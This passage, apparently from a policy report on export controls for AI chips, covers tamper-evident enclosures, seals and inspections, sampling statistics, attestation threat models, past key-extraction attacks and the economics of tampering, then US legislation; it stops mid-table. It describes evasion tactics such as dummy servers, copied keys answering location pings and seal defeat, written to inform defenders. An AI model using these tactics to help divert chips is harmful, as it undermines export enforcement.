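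Some designers extend protection to the whole room. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to prevent theft of AI models, calls for radio-shielded racks in specially built facilities with double-door entrances. These measures work against outsiders, but in the Singapore case the cloud company itself would control who enters.

### Protecting only the part that holds the key

A separate component that stores a key and signs nonces is much easier to enclose than an AI chip. It uses at most a few watts, so its heat can escape through resin. A challenge and its signed answer are only a few hundred bytes, so the component needs no fast links. It has no pump or fan to wear out, and its manufacturer can replace it whole.

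Keeping the key in a separate protected component leaves the GPU exposed. Like a TPM on the motherboard, the component can be separated from the GPU, so it could stay in Singapore while the GPU goes to Shenzhen. If the component is meant to enforce a licence, an attacker can leave it intact and alter the wire or circuit it uses to stop the GPU. Building the component into the GPU's silicon prevents the separation, but the circuits that use the key then share a power supply with a large processor that the owner controls.

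The US military project GUARD is trying to combine a protected component with ordinary Nvidia GPUs. According to DoD's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025), the component will check that its surroundings are safe before it lets the GPU process critical information. The $4.8 million project is meant to raise the technology from level 2 or 3 to level 5 on a nine-level readiness scale, roughly from an early concept to components tested in realistic conditions.

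MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026), a fact sheet from August, lists Nvidia as a technical adviser but gives no test results. Northrop Grumman leads the project, the University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities and Battelle models the security. GUARD is for small, low-power equipment in the field, so its success wouldn't solve the problem of cooling a data-centre rack.

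### Destroying the chip

Since a GPU can keep computing without its signing key, some designers want the enclosure to destroy the chip when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne mention nanothermite, a reactive material that could burn through critical parts of the chip. According to DoD, the US Army Research Laboratory has $0.60 million to improve the printability, shelf life and consistency of an ink made of reactive porous silicon. All three would matter in mass production.

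*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a cruder approach. Researchers used commercial detonators, which cost about $9 each, on an older Nvidia GPU, the P100. Some tests pulverised the chip, and others left it intact. The price excludes the permits, staff training, transport approval and disposal that explosives require. The researchers have yet to build and certify a container that people could handle without a licence. A false alarm could also injure a technician, so this method would need far better evidence of reliability than an enclosure that only erases a key.

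The first flexHEG report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, recommends keeping the tamper sensors and the destructive mechanism separate from the processor that enforces the rules. Otherwise, someone who hacked that processor over a network might be able to destroy thousands of chips at once.

### How soon, and at what cost

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure for data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce results in one to three years. The team would have to study how data centres handle repairs, choose among existing seals, locks and cameras, and ideally have outsiders try to defeat the enclosure. The project is one of four in a flexHEG programme that they expect to cost between $10 million and $100 million in total. They don't give a timetable for a tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand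 attacks by a state, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether one is feasible.

ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the flexHEG reports, could fund some of this work through its Scaling Trust programme. The programme mainly concerns secure cooperation between AI agents, but ARIA confirms that research on tamper-resistant hardware is eligible. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £100,000 to £3 million per team for projects of 3 to 18 months, from a total of nearly £50 million. One award could pay for the tamper-evident project, but probably not for a new kind of enclosure ready for mass production.

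At least one company, the start-up TamperSec, is developing protective enclosures for AI chips. In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says that these enclosures prevent modifications to the chips at the scale of nanometres, which is far smaller than the 0.3 mm holes that Immler and colleagues used as their limit. The notice includes no measurements to support this claim.

A commercial enclosure would also have to be cheap. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of roughly 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. For a $25,000 GPU, that is $250 to $500, or $1,250 under regulation. This would have to cover the wall, the sensors, any battery, the extra cooling parts and the GPUs lost to false alarms.

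## Can seals and inspections reveal tampering in the field?

A seal costs far less than a protective enclosure and needs no change to the chip, so an inspector could put one on the eight-GPU server in Singapore today. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) distinguishes seals, which only record entry, from locks, which resist it. Defeating a seal means opening the container and resealing it, with the original seal or a copy, so that the next inspector accepts it. Cutting the seal off is not enough, because the inspector will find it broken or missing.

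### What an inspector needs besides the seal

Suppose an exporter puts a numbered seal across the edge of a server's lid, and a year later an inspector finds a seal there with the right number. This is good evidence that nobody has opened the lid, but only under certain conditions.

The seal needs a unique identity that is hard to copy, so a printed number is a poor choice. Its surface must be hard to restore, so that opening it does lasting damage. The inspector needs a record of how the seal looked when it was fitted, to tell old scratches from new ones. The inspector also needs training to recognize a reopened seal. The cloud company must have no access to the records. If it could edit the database, it could open the server, fit a new seal and enter the new number.

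Johnston says that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its *use protocol*, the procedures for everything from buying and storing seals to inspecting and disposing of them. He also warns that inventory tags such as bar codes are rarely much use for detecting tampering. The serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case were tags of this kind.

### How nuclear inspectors use seals

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seal containers of nuclear material and may return years later to check whether anyone has opened them. They also seal their own surveillance cameras. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, more than 17,000 of these were passive seals, which need no power.

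The traditional passive seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. An inspector runs a wire around the container, brings its ends together inside the seal and snaps a cap on. The inner surfaces have unique markings, which the IAEA records before issuing the seal. To check the markings, the inspector has to cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters in Vienna.

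Inspectors can check a newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, on site. They take three reference photographs when attaching it and compare them with new ones at the next visit. Another design, called COBRA, uses a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which creates a pattern that inspectors can also check on site.

According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals*, the agency currently also limits a site's operator to either applying seals or removing them, but not both.

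Someone who did both could open the container in between and leave the records looking complete. The same paper explains that the rule is becoming a burden because Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel will need seals applied and removed almost daily for decades, and sending an inspector every time would strain the agency's resources.

### What carries over to servers

Reference photographs, random patterns and the rule about operators would all work for servers. The main difference is that a container of spent fuel can stay shut for years, while a server has to be opened for repairs. At the replacement rate Avellar cites, a company with 2,000 eight-GPU servers would have to open about 72 a year just to replace failed GPUs. Under the nuclear rule, the company's technician could cut the old seal and keep it for the next inspection, but someone else would have to fit the new one.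 The server might sit idle until that person arrived.

The IAEA also has more access than BIS. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, under safeguards agreements with 190 states. BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all types of controlled exports, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

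### Johnston's tests of seals

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports on 198 seals tested by a team that Johnston led at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The seals ranged from cheap, simple ones to expensive electronic ones, and many were in use for critical purposes. The team devised and demonstrated 289 attacks, and every seal failed quickly against low-tech methods available to almost anyone. Price was a poor guide to quality, and the high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many of the simple ones.

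Johnston disagrees with people who conclude from such results that seals are worthless, and points out that few people expect a safe to be unbreakable either. Johnston and colleagues found that simple changes to a seal or its use could often improve it dramatically, but users almost never made them. They call for better procedures and better training for inspectors. Johnston also says that his team usually saw a product too late to change it. For AI servers, this suggests that an export authority should have specialists attack a seal and its inspection procedure before ordering thousands.

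He also proposes an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened the container and erases it at the first opening. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives the attacker time to hide that evidence. One prototype, with parts costing under $8, calculates a code that changes over time and shows it only when the container opens. The inspector compares the code with the one expected for that moment. An attacker who opened the container earlier has erased all the future codes and can't recreate them. The seal also exposes an inspector who reports a check without making it. Erasing a GPU's signing key when someone lifts the lid works on the same principle.

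### Inspecting the Singapore server

An inspection would use both the seal and the electronic evidence. The inspector would bring a copy of the registry of paired identities, with the server's serial number and photographs of its seal added.

1. The inspector counts the servers on the site and picks this one at random.
2. The inspector compares the serial number on the case with the registry.
3. Before anyone touches the lid, the inspector photographs the seal and compares it with the reference photographs.
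4. The inspector opens the lid and counts the GPUs.
5. With the server running but cut off from outside networks, the inspector connects a laptop, sends a fresh nonce to each GPU and to the TPM, and checks the signed answers.
6. The inspector compares the keys with the registry, asks the company to explain any replacement, and fits and photographs a new seal.

Cutting the network connection in the fifth step stops the server from forwarding the nonces to GPUs in Shenzhen, but it doesn't expose a small computer inside the case that holds copies of the GPUs' keys. To rule that out, the inspector could have the server run a calculation that only eight working H100s could finish in the time allowed. The hardware fingerprint that Tee and Happel tested might also help, since its long running time doesn't matter when the inspector is beside the machine.

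The alleged Super Micro scheme shows which of these steps matter most. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance team, and some of those used in an August 2025 audit were used again for the Commerce Department's inspection. If the allegations are true, the replicas would have passed a count and, once labeled, a serial number comparison, but they could not have produced a signature on request. To test for one, an inspector would have had to insist on unpacking a few of the replicas, which were boxed in a warehouse, and connecting them to power.

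Aarne and Petrie suggest two additions for flexHEG devices that would also suit ordinary GPUs. Each device could log when it was on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps, since tampering with a GPU in a laboratory usually requires removing it from its server. A trusted party could also install tamper-resistant cameras, placed so that they reveal nothing about the computations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar mix of registry, random inspections and cameras. They think this approach is technically feasible now but that getting governments to grant access will be hard.

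An altered GPU is harder to find than a missing one. If an attacker has opened the chip's package and resealed it neatly, the signature will still be valid and the inspector may not notice. A laboratory might find the damage, but if it had to cut the packages open, examining 59 GPUs worth $25,000 each would destroy almost $1.5 million of hardware.

### Visits, video and mail

Inspectors don't always have to travel. In a video inspection, the owner's staff carry a camera around the data centre while an auditor directs them. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends selected hardware to the inspector.

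| Check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On site | The inspector can choose, open and test any server | Travel and skilled staff |
| Video | No travel, so it can happen often | The owner controls what the camera shows |
| Mail-in | A laboratory can examine the hardware closely | The chip's normal location remains unknown |

Avellar warns that video is easier to stage than a visit, and that an owner could use AI to generate the feed. The auditor can make faking harder by requesting actions the owner could not have prepared for, such as opening the ninth server in the third row and having its GPUs sign a new nonce. Even then, the auditor has to trust that the cables lead where they appear to.

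Mail-in checks give the owner time to retrieve a chip from elsewhere. If the cloud company has a week to send in the fifth GPU, it can fetch the chip from Shenzhen, mail it in and send it back afterwards. Mail-in checks are more useful for examining a GPU for physical damage after an inspector has removed it from the server in person.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't test every server, so they take a random sample. Let *f* be the share of servers that are missing or altered, and *n* the number that the inspector checks. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a good server, and the probability that all *n* do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one bad server is therefore

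*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the servers are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. If only 1% are missing, reaching the same chance takes 299 checks. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of servers affected, so finding a problem that affects one server in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks.

The size of the data centre barely affects how many checks are needed, as long as it has far more servers than the inspector samples. A small data centre needs fewer checks because the inspector never picks the same server twice. If 5 of 100 servers are missing, the inspector needs 45 checks instead of 59.

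The choice of unit matters more, because if a smuggler takes whole servers, the eight GPUs in each server are either all present or all missing. Checking every GPU in eight servers then produces 64 signatures but only eight independent checks, which give a 34% chance of finding a 5% shortfall.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a bad server. If the probability of recognising one is *q*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qf*)^*n*. An inspector who misses half of the bad servers they check needs 119 checks for a 95% chance of detecting a 5% shortfall. If the inspector only reads labels and the owner has relabelled every dummy, *q* is zero and more checks will not help. *q* could also be low for an inspection that relied on seals alone, given how easily the Los Alamos team defeated them.

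Grunewald proposes a larger programme, in which importers would have to hire private auditors accredited by BIS. He estimates that for each million AI chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if auditors have to fly in and test servers one by one. Grunewald expects them to count the servers and examine only a few closely, so well-made dummies would reduce the detection rate. The auditors would also depend on the companies they inspect for business, although BIS would approve their plans and could penalise them for failing to carry them out.

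### Why notice helps the smuggler

In the sampling formula, *f* is the value on the day of the visit. If the cloud company has shipped 5% of its servers to Shenzhen and gets two weeks' notice of an inspection, it may be able to bring some back or borrow servers from another site. The inspector would then find nothing missing, however large the sample.

Even if the owner knows the inspection date, it helps to keep secret which servers will be checked until the inspector arrives. An owner who can replace only a few of the missing servers then has to guess which ones the inspector will pick. The owner can still fill every gap with a dummy, so the inspector also has to demand signatures. Inspecting all of a company's sites on the same day would stop it from moving the same working servers between them.

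The proposed Chip Security Act allows "periodic on-site audits" as one security measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that owners who know when auditors will come can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

### When the risk deters a smuggler

Inspections can also prevent smuggling if the risk of getting caught makes it unprofitable. For a smuggler who cares only about money, and who keeps the proceeds even if caught, the condition is

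*pL* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection and punishment, *L* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from smuggling.

The resale margin on the Singapore server is $100,000 to $200,000, before the smuggler's costs. If the chance of punishment were 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $400,000 to $800,000 per server. At 95%, a penalty of about $105,000 to $211,000 would be enough.

Good sampling raises the chance of detection, but detection doesn't always lead to punishment. A dissolved shell company can't pay a fine, and an inspector who finds an empty warehouse may not know whom to charge. The penalty therefore has to reach people or companies that expect to stay in business. The most serious charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, but one of the three defendants was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026.

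### CSET's comparison of inspections and pings

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five categories of methods for checking where exported chips are:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and pings

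Feldgoise said in an interview with Tavenner that the CSET team judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. The team recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

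The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that qualified, modelling the cost of each and the expected number of diverted chips detected. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still says that pings have serious limitations, and sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on leads.

Pings would plausibly be cheaper at large scale, because the same landmarks can check one million chips or ten million, while inspection costs grow with the number of chips. IAPS estimates that a worldwide network of landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Grunewald's figure for inspecting one million chips is $2.5 million, the low end of that range. On his figures, the cost difference would be smaller than CSET's result suggests, at least while the number of chips is small.

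The comparison also depends on how often smugglers fool each method. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers divert 1,000 chips, and that $5 million buys either pings that detect 900 of them or inspections that detect 300. Pings then cost about $5,600 per detected chip and inspections about $16,700. Now suppose that smugglers copy the keys from some of these chips and leave behind laptops that use the keys to answer pings. Pings will miss those chips, but an inspector who looks for the GPUs can still discover that they are gone. Once smugglers have copied the keys of more than two-thirds of the diverted chips, inspections detect more diverted chips per dollar.

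That share is probably close to zero for a small reseller without a laboratory, and CSET's ranking is reasonable. This is much less certain for a state. Scher and Thiergart considered existing chips likely to be insecure against the most capable governments. The share could also rise suddenly if someone found a firmware flaw that exposed the keys, and an average over many scenarios would not reflect that risk well.

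Avellar suggests using pings to detect problems first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. This is an efficient way to investigate missing answers, but a laptop with a copied key answers every ping on time, so inspectors have no reason to visit. An export authority would therefore need to reserve some inspections for randomly chosen servers whose pings look normal.

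## How much protection can be expected when the owner is the opponent?

How often smugglers could copy a GPU's key depends on how well the chip resists laboratory attacks, and chip makers promise little resistance. Nvidia, Intel and AMD designed their confidential-computing products for customers who rent machines in someone else's data centre, and all three exclude serious physical attacks from the threats they claim to protect against. The TPM specification covers a hostile user with physical access, but only one of moderate ability.

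### What the makers promise

A product's *threat model* is the set of attacks it is meant to withstand. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's threat model covers software attacks, attempts to bring back old software or data, attacks on the cryptography, and "basic physical attacks", by which Nvidia means attaching a device to the wires between components to read the data. Opening the chip would presumably count as a "sophisticated" attack, which Nvidia excludes. It also excludes denial of service, such as cutting off a GPU's power or network connection.

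Even Nvidia's promise to protect against attacks on wires depends on other companies. A confidential job keeps some of its data in the server's main memory, and Nvidia leaves encrypting that memory to the CPU's maker. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats this encryption with a device attached to the memory's wires. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. An attack that Nvidia aims to prevent can therefore succeed against the CPU its system relies on.

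The TPM specification comes closer to what export controls need. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) sets the requirements for certifying PC TPMs under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. It states that a physical attacker "may be a hostile user", and requires that the TPM resist tampering and not leak secrets through its power consumption, emissions or timing. But evaluators only have to confirm that the TPM resists attackers with "Moderate" potential, which is lower than the level makers of bank-card chips commonly choose.

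| Product | Physical attacks covered | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Reading data from the wires between components | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Intel's confidential CPUs | None of the TEE.fail type | Devices attached to the memory's wires |
| AMD's confidential CPUs | None | All physical attacks |
| Certified TPMs for PCs | Tampering by a hostile user of moderate ability | Stronger attackers |

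### Why protection for a tenant may not bind the owner

A tenant who rents a GPU can refuse to send data until the GPU passes its attestation check. A government has nothing similar to withhold after a GPU is exported, because the GPU will train models for its owner whether or not anyone trusts its attestation reports.

The owner also controls the settings. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the hypervisor can switch confidential mode on or off for each GPU. The Singapore cloud company controls the hypervisor. Some protections, such as blocking a debugging interface, come with this mode. A tenant can check that the mode is on, but an owner using its own GPU can leave it off.

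Nvidia's exclusion of denial of service also matters more when the owner is the opponent. A tenant who loses a network connection can complain or move to another provider, but a smuggler may unplug the network deliberately, since that is the easiest way to avoid a location check.

The owner can also spend years trying to extract the GPU's identity key, because that key has to last as long as the chip. By contrast, the temporary keys that protect a tenant's data in confidential mode last only until the session ends, when the GPU destroys them.

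### The public record

Pay-television companies faced this problem in the 1990s and early 2000s. Pirates altered or copied the smart cards that unlocked channels and sold them cheaply to viewers. The companies responded by disabling pirate cards remotely and replacing whole generations of genuine cards.

Later smart-card chips were much stronger but still had flaws that exposed keys. In 2017, researchers found that software from the chip maker Infineon had generated weak keys for millions of smart cards and TPMs. An attacker could work out a private key with computing time that cost at most tens of thousands of dollars. Infineon issued an update. In 2024, the French security firm NinjaLab used about $11,000 of equipment to copy a key from a YubiKey, a small login device with an Infineon chip. The YubiKey's manufacturer changed its new devices but couldn't update those already sold. NinjaLab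 said the weakness had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 top-level certification evaluations.

TPMs have a similar record. *TPM-FAIL* recovered signing keys from an Intel firmware TPM and a certified discrete TPM without special equipment, and both makers released updates. NCC Group's *TPM Genie* describes how someone with brief access to a server, such as a rogue data-centre employee, could tamper with the messages between a TPM and its host. It says that designers rarely consider such attacks.

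Confidential-computing processors have had the most problems. Ansari describes the history of SGX, Intel's older system, as "cautionary". Researchers repeatedly gained access to protected data, often with software alone, and Intel responded with updates. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let a server's administrator load unapproved low-level code onto AMD's server CPUs. The flaw undermined the CPUs' attestation, and AMD fixed it with an update.

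TEE.fail was different because the makers offered no fix. Two similar attacks had already worked on servers with an older type of memory, and SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail extended the method to the latest confidential processors from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost under $1,000. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel attestation report with meaningless measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The post adds that a microcode update can't repair the circuits that encrypt the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that software countermeasures are possible but probably expensive, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

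TEE.fail also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, but only by attacking the CPU. It isn't evidence that anyone has extracted an H100's own key. The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU, so the wires between them are much harder to reach. The attack still matters for location checks, because a program on the CPU would pass messages to the GPU, and a forged attestation report could make an altered program look genuine.

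This record probably understates how vulnerable AI chips are. Researchers can buy smart cards and TPMs for a few dollars and ruin dozens of them, but few can afford to do that with GPUs that cost $25,000 each. Smugglers and states also have no reason to publish what they find.

### One chip at a time, or a whole product line

For policy, the most important feature of a weakness is how much work it takes to exploit again. Some weaknesses require an attacker to open and probe every chip. Others, such as a firmware flaw, may take months of research to exploit the first time, but then anyone with a copy of the resulting program can use it on every chip of that model.

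Many weaknesses fall in between. Infineon's mistake affected a whole product line, but an attacker still had to pay for the computing time to break each key. TEE.fail works on several generations of CPU, but someone has to attach equipment to each server whose key they want.

A single stolen key can also do more damage if the verifier accepts reports from any genuine device. If an export authority checked only that a report came from a genuine Intel CPU, a smuggler could use one stolen key to sign false reports for thousands of altered servers. Requiring the key registered to each server would force the smuggler to obtain a different key for each one.

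The number of chips an attacker must compromise also depends on the goal. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on AI development would require compromising many chips, while stealing a powerful model from a protected system might require only one. Smuggling is closer to the first case, because one unlocked GPU is of little use to a company that wants to train a leading model.

### When tampering pays

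Let *F* be the one-time cost of developing a tampering technique, *c* the cost of using it on each chip, and *g* the gain from each chip. The attacker breaks even after *N* chips, where

*N* = *F*/(*g* − *c*)

Suppose the technique costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to use, and each chip brings in $10,000. The attacker then makes $8,000 per chip, recovers the development cost after 625 chips, and has a profit of $75 million after 10,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for an H100.

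| One-time cost | Cost per chip | Gain per chip | Chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2,000 | $10,000 | 625 |
| $50 million | $2,000 | $10,000 | 6,250 |
| $5 million | $9,000 | $10,000 | 5,000 |
| $5 million | $12,000 | $10,000 | Never |
| $5 million | $2,000 | $3,000 | 5,000 |
| $5 million | $2,000 | $25,000 | 218 |

Raising the cost of tampering from $2,000 to $9,000 per chip has almost as much effect as making the research ten times more expensive. Only the higher per-chip cost can make tampering unprofitable however many chips are involved.

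How much an attacker gains by breaking the protection depends on what the protection does. If a copied key cuts the risk of punishment from 50% to 10% and the penalty is $25,000 per chip, the key is worth $10,000 per chip. Breaking a usage lock is worth more. At the resale margins estimated earlier, the attacker would break even after 477 chips if the margin is $12,500 per chip, or after 218 if it is $25,000.

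If tampering ruins one $25,000 GPU in ten, the average contribution per attempt falls from $8,000 to $4,500, and the attacker needs 1,112 attempts to break even. If it ruins more than about 23% of them, the attacker loses money however many attempts they make. A design that makes chips likely to break during tampering may therefore be a good deterrent even if a skilled laboratory sometimes succeeds.

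A product-wide flaw doesn't change the break-even point much. If using the flaw costs $10 per chip instead of $2,000, the attacker still has to process 501 chips to break even. The main difference is that the technique can spread, because once the program leaks, the next smuggler has no development cost and profits starting with the first chip.

### Why imperfect protection can still help

Defenders of these controls can reply that most smugglers are not states. Developing the $5 million technique would cost a reseller with 100 GPUs $50,000 per chip, far more than it could earn. The reseller might instead pay a specialist laboratory, as television viewers bought pirated cards, but a laboratory that advertises this service is easier for investigators to find.

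Unique keys keep the cost of attacking each chip high, as long as no copies exist outside the chips. Nertney says Nvidia destroys every other copy of a GPU's private identity key during manufacture, but outsiders can't easily check the factory's procedures.

Layered checks help if they don't all depend on the same secret. A smuggler with a copied key can defeat both attestation and a timed ping, but inspectors can still notice that a GPU is missing from its server. The 625 GPUs in the example would fill 79 servers. If inspectors tested a random 5% of servers each year and always noticed missing GPUs, they would have a 98% chance of discovering at least one of the 79. An expensive technique forces the smuggler to operate on a large scale, which makes discovery more likely.

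### A state can spread the cost

Sceptics can reply that a large fixed cost matters little to a state. Epoch AI's median estimate was that smugglers took 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. A $5 million programme spread over that many chips comes to about $11 each, and even a $1 billion programme comes to about $2,100. A state might also pay more than the resale price for computing power it can't get any other way.

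A state may be limited by time on specialised equipment. Processing 466,000 chips in two years would take about 640 machines running continuously if each chip needed a full day on one machine, but only five if each chip needed ten minutes. The scale of such work therefore depends more on the unknown time per chip than on the state's research budget.

Ansari calls the gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access "substantial" but "narrowing". For now, an export authority shouldn't rely on a GPU's signature alone if the GPU may have reached a state laboratory. It can reasonably give the signature more weight when the suspect is a small reseller, unless a product-wide flaw has become public.

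### Recovering after a compromise

What the manufacturer can repair depends on what the attacker has broken:

| What has failed | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's identity key | Revoke its certificate | The GPU still runs and can't get a new built-in key |
| Updatable firmware | Release a fixed version and reject reports from older ones | Owners can refuse to install it, and any stolen identity keys still work |
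| The permanent first program or a circuit | Correct the next generation of chips | Every chip already sold keeps the flaw |
| A cryptographic method built into the circuits | Replace the hardware | Old chips may stay in use for years |

If an attacker has copied an unknown number of keys, the authority may have to choose between trusting the whole product line and revoking it. Suppose smugglers have copied the keys of 5,000 GPUs out of a million. Revoking every certificate would stop the fraud, but would affect 199 uncompromised GPUs for each compromised one.

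Estonia faced a similar choice in 2017, when Infineon's weak keys were found in about 750,000 national identity cards. The government suspended the cards' certificates, and cardholders could install an update that replaced the keys. This worked because cardholders wanted their cards to function again, but the owner of a smuggled GPU would ignore such an update.

Under the Trusted Computing Group's profile, a TPM may no longer be certified after a firmware update. An export rule that accepted only certified versions could therefore penalise owners who promptly fixed a flaw.

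A manufacturer that responds quickly can still make tampering unprofitable. In the example, a laboratory that processed 50 chips a week would take twelve and a half weeks to break even. If the manufacturer found and fixed the weakness after two months, the attacker would lose money, as long as the chips needed the update to keep working. This favours short-lived licences, though they also increase the risk that an honest customer's GPUs will stop working.

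### Who has tested AI chips

Independent researchers have begun to examine Nvidia's system, mostly through its software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) is an earlier version of the study that traced how an H100 starts up. The researchers also ran experiments to look for weaknesses and reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not access some components, so they offered "well-reasoned speculations" about how those work.

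Other research assumes that the hardware is sound. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified their attestation protocol, but their proof treats the H100 as trusted, so an export authority can't use it to judge how well the GPU protects its key.

Existing certification schemes wouldn't fill this gap without changes. PSA Certified (2022), for example, evaluates the root of trust in chips for internet-connected devices. Its laboratory tests are aimed at "scalable software attacks" and last a fixed time, which makes products easier to compare. The owner of a GPU, however, could attack it without a time limit.

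No laboratory with a realistic budget appears to have published a test in which it tried to extract keys from current AI chips and reported the cost. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still lists anti-tamper hardware as an open problem. Aarne and Petrie partly blame commercial pressure, since chip makers rush to release new products and buyers struggle to judge how secure those products are.

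Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly selected flexHEG devices to attack. The same could be done with GPUs, although 20 H100s would cost about $500,000. The most useful results would be the time and money needed for the first successful attack and for the tenth, along with the number of GPUs ruined. Evaluators of smart cards already score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The results from testing AI chips would replace the invented numbers in the break-even calculation.

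## What do law and industry now require?

As of 8 December 2026, US law does not require exported AI chips to show where they are. Congress is close to adding this requirement through the Chip Security Act, now part of the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will require some customers abroad to run location software. Neither measure would require a chip to be tamper-resistant.

### How the bill changed

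Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. The Senate version defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. A more specific amendment, offered that August in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would have required that, within a year of its becoming law, every covered chip have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export.

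By March 2026 the aim had shifted to detecting diversion. Rehman quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that month, which requires "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" "to the maximum extent practicable". The chip itself no longer has to report anything, because an inspector can confirm that it is not in China by finding it in Singapore, for example.

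In June, Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, offered a longer version without that phrase in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under his text, the Commerce Department would have to require verification only to the extent consistent with its own recommendations to Congress. It would have to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective and that preserve America's lead in technology. The department could therefore reduce its own duty by recommending little, whereas under the March wording a critic could argue that it had done less than was practicable.

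### Is it in the defence bill?

The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach unrelated measures to it. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), released on 8 December, also has divisions on water projects and forests.

The chip measures moved slowly through Congress. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats then blocked that version because of the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text. *US Congress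 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip bills needed. He approved them on 3 December.

The 8 December text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on it within days, and the Senate and the president would then need to approve it. Negotiators softened another chip bill, so they may also have changed the tracking rules. The terms below are from Huizenga's June amendment, and the final law could differ.

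### Four ways to comply

Huizenga's amendment covers products under control-list entries 3A090, 4A090 and some related entries, but only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes CPUs and network switch chips. The Commerce Department could accept any of four kinds of mechanism and set different rules for different regions and companies.

| Mechanism | What it would mean for the Singapore server | Main weakness |
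|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | An auditor visits and counts the GPUs | Dummies, or servers borrowed for the visit |
| Periodic attestations by a company | A trusted company declares that all the GPUs are accounted for | The company may be wrong or lying |
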